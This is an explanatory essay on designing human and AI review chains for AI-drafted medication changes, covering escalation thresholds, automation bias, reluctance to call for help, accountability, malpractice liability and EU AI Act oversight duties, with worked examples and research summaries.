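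People and AI can share blind spots too. Guo's pathologists did badly on the cases the AI got wrong, even when working alone. If two AI models share even more blind spots, *m* could be close to zero.

A test with seeded errors would not reveal this overlap unless the clinic copied the errors from the drafting model's mistakes. Giving the checker the drafting model's justification could create further overlap by priming its review. The clinic could instead have the checker work out the medication change from the patient's record and then compare the two results.

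AI reviewers can work well when the danger is easy to define, as with Anthropic's automated check for dangerous commands. Judging open-ended work is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and about 50% for random guessing.

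With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 69%, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, scores were near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Newer and generally more capable models are not necessarily better reviewers of this kind of work.

TASTE has little bearing on whether an AI can spot a drug interaction, because an established reference gives the answer. It is more relevant to drafts that require judgment, such as one about whether a frail patient should take another blood pressure drug. An AI reviewer could give a confident opinion on such a draft while adding almost nothing to safety.

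### When redundancy backfires

An extra reviewer could also make the chain less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in a 2004 paper, *The problem of redundancy problem*, which Cymek cites. More guards may produce less security if one of them is a thief or if a single failure defeats them all. Each guard may also relax because others are on duty, and managers who trust the extra protection may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

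The experiments partly support the worry about relaxing. The students who followed the robot are one example, and Cymek describes another, an earlier study in which two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time. Each checked so much less than a person working alone that the pair did not verify a significantly larger share of the automated decisions. But in the letter search, the circuit-board inspection and Cymek and Manzey's multitasking experiment, two checks caught more than a single check did. The Sydney study found neither clear benefit nor clear harm from double-checking.

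A simple calculation shows when relaxing would outweigh the help. Suppose the clinic adds an AI check before the nurse's review, and it catches a share *k* of the faulty drafts. The nurse caught 40% before, but now catches only a share *r* of those that remain. The new arrangement catches fewer errors if:

*k* + (1 − *k*)*r* < 0.4

If the AI check catches half the errors, adding it cannot reduce the total caught, even if the nurse stops looking altogether. But if it catches only 10%, the total caught falls whenever the nurse's catch rate drops below a third. The students who followed the robot found 22% fewer of the defects it had missed than students working alone. The same relative drop would take the nurse's catch rate from 40% to about 31%. Combined with an AI check that catches 10%, the total would be 38%, slightly less than the nurse caught alone.

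People usually relax less when they can see that a partner is unreliable. Cymek describes a document-checking study in which second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. The clinic's nurse, however, would see the errors that the AI check flagged but not the ones it missed. She could therefore trust a weak check as much as a strong one, so the clinic should tell her what share of real errors the check catches.

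Sagan worried that a guard might be a thief. In the clinic, the added reviewer is unlikely to be malicious but can still introduce errors, as when the physician spoils 3.7 correct drafts a day while fixing 1.2 faulty ones. Letting the extra reviewer flag a draft but not change it would reduce that risk, though someone would have to deal with the flags.

None of the experiments tested whether managers take more risks, because the researchers fixed the amount of work. Suppose the clinic, reassured by the physician's second reading, raises the daily load from 400 drafts to 600. At the same error rate, the AI produces 30 faulty drafts a day. If the nurse and physician together catch 46% of them, about 16 get through, compared with 12 when the nurse reviewed 400 drafts alone. Even if they catch 64%, nearly 11 get through, so the larger workload cancels most of the benefit of a second reviewer.

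## When should a case go up to an expert?

The clinic's physician does not have time to re-read all 400 drafts, so the clinic has to decide which ones to send up. In principle, it can calculate an escalation threshold, which is the level of risk or doubt at which a case must go to a more expert tier.

### What an expert's review is worth

Suppose the decision on a draft has a probability *p* of being wrong if the nurse makes it alone, and *e* if the physician reviews it. A wrong decision causes a loss *L*, and the review costs *C*. Sending the draft up lowers the expected loss by (*p* − *e*) × *L*, so it is worth doing when:

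(*p* − *e*) × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *e* + *C*/*L*

If the physician is wrong 1% of the time, an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $150, the threshold for referral is 1% + $150/$10,000, or 2.5%. The $150 has to cover the physician's time, the nurse's time explaining the referral, the patient's wait, and the visits with other patients that the physician gives up.

| Loss from an error | Review cost as a share of the loss | Send up if the nurse's error risk exceeds |
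|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15% | 16% |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.15% | 1.15% |

A 5% risk of error therefore justifies calling the physician about a blood thinner but not about a skin cream. The threshold also depends on how often the expert is wrong. If the physician is wrong 5% of the time on heart drugs, the threshold for a $10,000 error rises to 6.5%, and the clinic might do better to ask a cardiologist or a pharmacist.

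Estimating *p* is harder, and the nurse needs more than an average. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 95% of the time, 5.9% of decisions are still wrong after the nurse's review. If each error cost $10,000 and the nurse used that average for every draft, the nurse would have to send up all 400. The rule saves expert time only if somebody can tell the risky drafts from the safe ones.

A nurse who does not know that diltiazem and bisoprolol interact might put the risk of that draft at 0.5%, while a pharmacist would put it above 50%. Even a knowledgeable nurse would struggle to tell a 2% risk from a 3% risk. The nurse would also get little practice at this, because the physician comments on the drafts the nurse refers but rarely on those the nurse approves.

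### Why juniors do not call

People who suspect a problem may keep it to themselves. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) describes trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. The group's *Preserving Professional Credibility* (2009) examines how trainees decide whether to ask. The researchers observed teams in three Canadian teaching hospitals for 216 hours, then held 36 in-depth interviews based on videotaped scenes. The 124 participants were mostly residents, attendings and medical students.

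When deciding whether to ask a supervisor, trainees considered how important the clinical question was and whether it lay within their role. They also considered their own skill, whether the supervisor was available and approachable, and who would be evaluating them. They thought that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. To protect it, they prepared an argument for why the question mattered, saved questions for a good moment, worked out a plan before asking, or chose whom to ask.

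Some of these habits are good medical practice. A trainee who makes a plan before calling has at least thought about the patient, although presenting the plan can sway the supervisor's own assessment. Waiting for a good moment to ask a question is more worrying if the patient is getting worse. The study shows what trainees consider, but not how often concern for credibility delays a call or harms anyone.

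Supervisors can make the reluctance worse. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how trainees learn at work, concludes that clear guidance on when to call encourages trainees to seek support. Supervisors discourage it by showing impatience, mentioning how busy they are or complaining about earlier calls. This may matter only when the need for help is unclear, but in a review chain those cases depend most on the reviewer's discretion.

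In *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, 19% of trainee family doctors thought that asking for help during a consultation lowered the patient's opinion of their competence, while 25% thought it raised it. Trainees who had worked at their practice for less than six months were more likely to think that asking lowered the patient's opinion. If nurses are similar, a new nurse may be the most reluctant to call for help.

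Reporting someone else's unsafe practice is harder than asking for help. The British Sociological Association's *One in five resident doctors keep silent when witnessing unsafe clinical practices* describes a survey of more than 1,100 resident doctors in 25 English hospitals. In the previous year, 20% had kept silent about some unsafe practices for fear of conflict, and 22% because they thought speaking up would be futile. A nurse who believes the clinic's AI is unsafe, and that management has already paid for it, might keep silent for the same reasons.

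The escalation rule creates a credibility problem. When the risk of error is exactly 2.5%, the nurse would have decided correctly alone in 39 of every 40 referred cases. A physician who treats those 39 referrals as a waste of time will teach the nurse to refer less, even though the nurse is applying the rule correctly.

### Triggers that do not depend on doubt

A fixed trigger requires escalation whenever a stated condition is met, whether or not the first-line reviewer is worried. British hospitals use one called NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. Staff score each of six vital signs from 0 to 3. GPnotebook, a medical reference site, lists them as breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) and *Chart 4* (2017) set out what must happen at each total score.

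| Score | Required response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Routine monitoring, at least every 12 hours |
| 1–4 | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 for any single sign | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | The nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment by someone competent to treat acutely ill patients |
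| 7 or more | An urgent or emergency response by a team that includes staff with critical care skills |

Three signs that score 2, 2 and 1 add up to 5 and require an urgent assessment, although none of them alone would require a call to the medical team. A junior nurse does not have to know what is wrong with the patient or argue that the call is justified. At low scores, however, the system still relies on the nurse's judgment.

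NEWS2 also has a rule for missing information. New confusion scores 3, and the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 additional guidance* recommends assuming that a patient's confusion is new if staff do not know. The clinic could treat gaps in its records the same way, by sending any order for a new heart drug to the physician if nobody has confirmed the patient's drug list since a hospital stay. That rule could have stopped the diltiazem order, whereas a trigger for "diltiazem with a beta-blocker" would have missed it because the record did not list the bisoprolol.

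*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses fixed triggers to escalate AI-written medication instructions for patients. The pipeline holds an instruction for mandatory review if its dose or timing contradicts the medication record, a safety warning is missing, or the text is too hard for the intended reader. Supervisors also watch how often the system escalates, since a change in that rate may mean that the AI or its inputs have changed. The researchers built the pipeline but have not tested it with users.

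### When staff ignore the trigger

A rule about when to call for help works only if people follow it. Hillman and colleagues tested such a rule in the MERIT trial, which Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) summarise in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*. A medical emergency team of doctors and nurses comes to a ward when a patient deteriorates, without waiting for the heart to stop. The researchers randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to continue as before. The first group spent four months training staff and attached the criteria for calling the team to every ID badge. The trial then ran for six months.

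Hospitals with the new teams had more emergency calls, at 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths was 5.31 per 1,000 in hospitals with the teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.64).

Staff often did not call the team, which may explain part of this result. They called for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Staff wore the criteria on a badge, but this did not ensure that they measured the vital signs, recognised that the patient met the criteria, and called.

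The trial also had too little statistical power to rule out a useful benefit. Serious events were rarer and varied more between hospitals than the researchers had expected. The researchers later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals to detect a 30% reduction. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell in both groups during the study, which made any difference harder to detect.

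An AI review chain can avoid some of these missed calls because software can send a draft to the physician without waiting for the nurse to act, though the physician still has to open it.

### A way around the first-line reviewer

Martha Mills, aged 13, developed sepsis in an English hospital in 2021 after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier. Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in May 2024, lets patients and families request an urgent review. Staff can also ask a different team for a review if they think their own team is not responding.

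NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 4,047 helped to identify acute deterioration. Staff changed treatment for 2,310 patients and moved 524 of them to a higher level of care, which NHS England calls potentially life-saving. About 6,000 other calls led staff to deal with problems such as delayed medication, poor communication or discharge plans.

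Subtracting the staff calls from the totals shows who found what.

| Caller | Calls | Helped identify deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,781 | 1,080 | 61% |
| Patients and families | 10,520 | 2,967 | 28% |

Staff calls were about twice as likely as calls from patients and families to identify deterioration, but patients and families identified nearly three times as many cases in total. If only staff could call, the helpline would miss most of these cases. The staff calls also suggest that reluctance to challenge colleagues is a problem in practice, since trained clinicians used the helpline to get a response their own team had not given.

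These figures have no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 524 patients would have moved to a higher level of care anyway. Access is also uneven. In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. An evaluation of three hospitals found barriers for people who were isolated or had cognitive impairments or language difficulties, some of whom may need the rule most.

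Use of Martha's Rule is still growing. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. Merope Mills, Martha's mother, said in NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule* (2026) that people were not overusing the process. The NHS plans to extend it to every emergency department by March 2028, after a pilot in seven hospital trusts required no extra clinical staff. But the pilot received only 69 calls in about six months, fewer than two per trust per month, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if calls became common.

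The clinic's equivalent would be a phone number that patients and pharmacists could call to have the physician review a medication change. The patient who takes bisoprolol knows about it even though the clinic's record doesn't list it. Someone would have to tell patients about the number and that an AI drafted the change.

### Letting the AI choose what goes up

The AI can also help decide which drafts need an expert. The simplest method is a confidence threshold, where the system sends an expert any draft on which the AI's confidence falls below, say, 95%. This works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that drafts it rates at 95% are right about 95% of the time. It also misses drafts that are wrong but rated with high confidence, as can happen with the diltiazem order when the AI's input doesn't include the bisoprolol.

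A single confidence threshold also doesn't account for how much a mistake would cost. Under the escalation rule, a draft with a 3% error risk can stay with the nurse if a mistake would cost $1,000, but a draft with a 1.5% risk should go to the physician if a mistake would cost $100,000, even though the AI is more confident in the second draft.

A method called learning to defer also takes the human's ability into account. Developers train a system on past cases that record both the correct answer and what a human decided. The system learns either to answer a case or to hand it over, and training penalises the system's errors on cases it answers and the human's errors on cases it hands over. Developers can add a penalty for each handover. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of error on one draft and 20% on another, and the physician's chances are 1% and 30%. A confidence threshold would send up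 the second draft first. A system that had learned to defer would send up the first and keep the second, because the physician is more likely than the AI to get the second wrong.

To use this method, the clinic would need physicians' decisions on many drafts, including ones the AI would normally keep, and a reliable way to establish the right answer. The system would also learn about the particular physicians in its training data, so its choices could be wrong if a new physician arrived or the same one became overloaded.

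In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a chain of language models that play nurse, physician and specialist. Each model rates a case's risk as low, medium, high or critical, separately rates its confidence in that rating, and recommends whether to send the case up. One recommendation to send it up is enough to propose the case to the next tier, which can accept it or return it with comments. The second tier accepted 85% of the cases proposed to it, and the third accepted 70%.

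The system tended to flag cases for human review when its confidence was high. The score measures confidence in the risk rating, and most ratings that scored above about 0.9 were for high or critical risks. Being 95% sure that a case is critical is a good reason to call a doctor, though Kim and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive. A clinic that escalated only low-confidence cases could have kept these critical cases from the doctor.

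The researchers also had six doctors review the system's work on 20 triage scenarios. With the doctors' feedback, the number of correct decisions rose from eight to twelve, and no correct decision became wrong. Four improvements in 20 cases could be due to chance (P = 0.125 by an exact test). The doctors agreed moderately about whether human review had been necessary, but hardly at all about whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks.

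In other tests, removing the first tier hurt results the most, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them at every tier. The clinic does the opposite: its less expert reviewer sees cases first. Language models playing roles are a poor substitute for nurses and physicians, but the reasoning applies to both, because later tiers never see the cases that the first tier doesn't send up.

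### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, has published one of the few accounts of selective review at scale. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the company's clients use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months. Clinicians could not have read them all, and the researchers argue that trying to would have led to fatigue and missed problems.

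The oversight has three layers. Before release, psychologists set limits on what the coach may do, such as barring it from diagnosing, recommending drugs or handling a crisis, and test it on simulated clients. During each conversation, a separate language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the danger seems serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

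Afterwards, another model scores every conversation for quality, and clinicians read a selection. They prioritize safety alerts and sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues say that this captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but they do not report how many conversations the system flagged. That number matters. If the system flags a share *f* of conversations, and flagged ones are four times as likely to be poor, the flagged group contains this share of all the poor conversations:

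4*f*/(1 + 3*f*)

Flagging 5% of conversations would catch 17% of the poor ones, and flagging 10% would catch 31%. To catch half, the system would have to flag 20%, and clinicians would have to read all of those roughly 70,000 conversations. Flagging helps clinicians find more poor conversations per hour of review, but most poor conversations could still go unread.

Clinicians' reviews also led the company to change the system. They noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted the threshold. The company reports fewer false alarms since then and no loss in detecting real danger. Clinicians also found that the coach sided too readily with clients in their disputes with other people, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could use.

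Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They did not compare this system with another way of choosing conversations to review, and they do not report how many crises the safety model missed. The study therefore supports selective review as a workable way to find and fix recurring faults, but it does not show how safe the coach is.

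### Ten expert hours a day

Suppose the clinic applies the 2.5% threshold and finds that 15% of its 400 daily drafts exceed it. Reviewing those 60 drafts at ten minutes each would take a physician ten hours a day. If the physician has only two hours, they can review 12, and the queue grows by 48 drafts a day unless the clinic adds staff.

The obvious response is to raise the threshold until only 12 drafts exceed it. Suppose the 60 drafts have these risks, and that each error costs $10,000:

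| Drafts | Error risk if the nurse decides | Errors prevented by expert review, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 2.28 |
| 18 | 8% | 1.26 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.90 |

Reviewing only the riskiest 12 prevents 2.28 errors and lets through 2.16 that the physician would have prevented. The clinic saves $7,200 by avoiding 48 reviews at $150 each, but the errors it lets through have an expected cost of $21,600. By its own figures, it should pay for more expert time or have the AI draft fewer changes.

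A higher threshold also implies a lower estimate of the harm from an error. With a review cost of $150, a threshold of 10% makes sense only if an error costs about $1,670, not $10,000. A clinic that raises its threshold because it is short of staff is acting as if injuries to its patients cost less than before. It may have no better choice that week, but it should record the shortage as the reason for the change and count the drafts that fall between the old and new thresholds.

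Keeping the threshold and hurrying the physician doesn't solve the problem either. A physician who reviews 60 drafts in two hours has two minutes for each. If the physician's error rate then rises from 1% to 4%, reviewing the 30 drafts with a 4% risk prevents no errors. The nurse may also see the queue and stop adding to it, which raises the threshold without anyone deciding to.

The clinic could instead reduce false alarms. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, warn that an ordinary language model that flags too much can overload human reviewers. They propose having cheaper models screen everything and a stronger model recheck whatever is flagged before a person sees it. Their framework is a design without experimental results. As an illustration, suppose 20 of the 400 drafts are faulty, and the first screen flags 18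 of them along with 38 sound ones. The physician would need over nine hours to review those 56 drafts. If a stronger model cleared 30 of the sound drafts and wrongly cleared one faulty one, the physician could review the remaining 25 in just over four hours, but one more error a day would be missed.

### What each route misses

Each way of choosing cases for the expert has its own blind spot.

| Route | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
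|---|---|---|
| Mandatory trigger | Known dangers, even if the nurse sees nothing wrong | Dangers that nobody listed, or that depend on missing information |
| Nurse's discretion | Unusual cases, and facts learned from the patient | Dangers the nurse does not recognise, or recognises but does not raise |
| Random audit | Any kind of error the auditor can recognise, including unexpected ones | Most individual errors, because the sample is small |

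Mandatory triggers suit severe dangers that software can identify from the record. The reviewer's discretion is better for what the record leaves out, but Jack Adcock's case showed that it cannot be the only safeguard. Random audits offer little protection, but they can show what triggers and discretion miss.

Suppose mandatory triggers send up eight of the day's 20 faulty drafts and the nurse refers three others. The remaining nine are among the 340 drafts that did not go up. If the physician audits a random 5% of those 340, or 17 drafts a day, they would find about one faulty draft every two days on average, and about nine over 20 working days. Finding nine implies that about 180 got through in that time, but with so few found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 340.

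The clinic can also learn from each of the nine errors. If five involve a missing kidney test, the clinic can make a missing test a mandatory trigger. If the nurse had doubts about several but did not want to bother the physician, changing how the physician responds to calls may help more than adding another trigger.

The audit takes nearly three hours of expert time a day, on top of the ten spent on escalated drafts, and most days it finds nothing. An overloaded clinic is therefore likely to cut the audit first, and then could not tell how many errors its higher threshold was letting through.

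## Who is accountable when several people approved the decision?

Some harmful drafts will reach patients whatever threshold the clinic sets. Suppose the diltiazem order is one of them. The patient takes the diltiazem with the bisoprolol, their heart slows dangerously, and they collapse and break a hip. The vendor built the AI, the clinic bought it, the nurse approved the order and the physician was in charge. Asking which of them is "accountable" combines four questions that can have different answers.

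| Question | What decides it | A possible answer in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Whether it would have happened without their act or omission | The nurse, but also whoever failed to enter the bisoprolol in the record |
| Who is to blame? | Whether they knew or should have known, and could have acted differently | The manager who gave the nurse 72 seconds per draft |
| Who owes compensation? | The law, contracts and insurance | The clinic, even if its managers did nothing wrong |
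| Who has to explain? | Their role, and what the patient is entitled to know | The physician, who never saw the order |

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. Thompson thought blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

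Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, tests the excuses that people in organisations commonly give, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. The clinic's nurse might say that any nurse with 72 seconds would have approved the order. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to blame the nurse less and the workload more, but the nurse's approval still helped cause the harm.

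Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The manager who set the nurse's workload did not know about this patient, but on Thompson's account, it is enough for accountability that the manager should have known mistakes of this kind were likely.

The blame assigned to all the individuals involved may add up to much less than the harm. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The clinic's case looks like fragmented responsibility, since one person set the workload, another approved the order and a third designed the software.

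Thompson argues that we should keep looking for responsible individuals despite this difficulty. He criticises the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for declining to judge the officials who made the key decisions, which he says leaves later officials with less to learn from.

### The person nearest the failure

People looking for someone to blame may settle on whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. But the person who takes the blame protects the technology, despite having had limited control over it.

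One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early news reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators made the wrong decision partly because their information was wrong, like a nurse whose screen omits a patient's beta-blocker.

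Certification rules can have a similar effect. US regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the pilot then fails to cope. Yet decades of research have shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly. A vendor could likewise say that its AI only drafts orders, so the reviewer is at fault whenever an order harms a patient.

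The nearest person may still deserve some blame. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misclassified her, and the car's own automatic braking was off. The safety driver had also been looking down, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and patients sued its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and that the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation had traced them to the software. She studies how the public, mainly in America, perceives blame, and she chose accidents that illustrate it, so they do not show how often courts or employers blame the wrong person.

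### The case for a signature

Requiring a named person to approve each decision has advantages. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025) makes the usual argument that clinicians contribute judgment, knowledge of the patient's circumstances and accountability. Clinicians also discuss uncertainty with patients and obtain consent, tasks that Rattan thinks nobody can delegate to an algorithm. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* goes further and calls human review the best way to keep patients safe, limit liability and preserve doctors' reasoning skills.

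*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers and health professionals mostly said that no single party could be responsible. Most patients were more immediately concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong or upset them.

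Even if a signature prevents no errors, it gives the patient someone to ask. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who answers for an AI-assisted decision, learn the reasons for it, have a person reconsider it and get a remedy. A name on a prescription tells the patient only who answers for the decision, and a physician who never saw the order can't give the reasons for it.

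The safety argument for requiring a signature is weaker. Rattan, who advises an organisation that defends doctors against claims, warns that as AI improves, the clinician may become the one who introduces errors. In the dermatology and pathology experiments described earlier, the AI alone already outperformed the doctors using it, which is consistent with that warning.

### Does accountability make people check?

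People who expect to answer for a decision may examine it more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than those who did not expect to justify anything.

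The same researchers, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, had less success with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, they had airline pilots fly simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

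Professional pilots probably feel responsible already, so an extra instruction may add little. The link between feeling accountable and checking more is also hard to interpret, because the researchers found it only afterwards and careful people may tend to do both. The clinic's nurse, who has a licence to lose, is probably more like the pilots than the students.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. The students became more careful when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance. A nurse whose manager asks only about the number of drafts cleared is accountable for speed instead. Accountability can also increase effort without supplying knowledge. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's notes were told to act as though they were responsible for the patient, yet their edits made the AI's diagnosis worse more often than better.

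### Who pays

In a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that the clinician breached it by not doing what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

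Two further rules matter when several people were involved. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Negligent supervision is the supervisor's or employer's own fault, such as giving a task to an untrained person or being unreachable when that person needs help. A supervising physician does not usually owe compensation for every mistake by a nurse the clinic employs, but may owe it for supervising badly. The details vary, and some US states make physicians legally responsible for the physician assistants they supervise.

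In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, the court applied these ideas to a chain of review. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the baby's oxygen readings too low. He asked a senior registrar to check it, but the registrar missed the mistake. Staff gave the baby too much oxygen, and he later became almost blind.

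In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the junior's inexperience did not lower the standard of care he owed, but that he had met that standard by asking for help. It held the health authority liable because the registrar, whom it employed, had been negligent. In 1988 the House of Lords ordered a new trial. The blindness had several possible causes and nobody had established that the oxygen was to blame, so the registrar's mistake did not settle whether anyone owed compensation for it.

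By the same reasoning, the clinic's nurse would be legally safer after referring a doubtful draft to the physician. That encourages the nurse to escalate, but only if the nurse has doubts. It also gives the nurse a reason to refer far more drafts than the physician has time to read.

These general rules are better settled than their application to AI. An AI cannot owe compensation, so a patient has to claim against a person or an organisation. It is much less clear how thoroughly a reasonable clinician must check an AI's output, particularly when the AI is usually better than the clinician. The Therac-25 lawsuits are a precedent for suing the maker of faulty medical software, but the technicians in those cases were not reviewing the software's decisions. The lawsuit against Cigna concerns an insurer's duties to its customers, so it is unlikely to settle who pays when a clinician approves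 a harmful AI draft.

A vendor's liability depends on the jurisdiction. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a patient harmed by a defect can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Many states let makers of drugs and medical devices meet their duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. If courts apply that rule to AI, a warning in the manual about incomplete drug lists could help the vendor's defence and hurt the clinic's.

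### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with the AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard 900 mg dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual 4,500 mg dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

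The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received. The journal prints one German figure as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
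| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first US survey, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Going against the AI therefore looked worse than departing from standard care. In the later US survey, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by only 0.42 points. The drop may reflect a change in opinion, or it may have arisen because the surveys used different recruitment companies.

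The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. The physicians rated the unusual dose much higher when the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the AI's recommendation made no statistically clear difference. German adults showed the opposite pattern.

These ratings could encourage rubber-stamping, since a clinician who agrees with the AI is easier to defend. But participants already knew that the treatment had harmed the patient, so a doctor who had rejected the AI looked like someone who had ignored a correct warning. Participants also heard no expert witnesses and gave ratings rather than verdicts. Nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint, including most for doctors who disagreed with the AI. The scenarios had only one clinician, so they do not show how jurors would divide blame between a nurse who approved an order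 and a physician who never saw it.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act assigns oversight duties before anything goes wrong. It divides them between the provider, usually the company that developed the AI, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in use. Neither article sets how many outputs one person may review.

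*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these duties to an AI that reads prostate scans. If an image is poor or the AI's output does not match the image, the user must be able to override the AI, send the scan to a radiologist and record why. The overseers must understand both the AI and how the hospital reads such scans.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both articles.

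| Type of high-risk AI | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, including most AI medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

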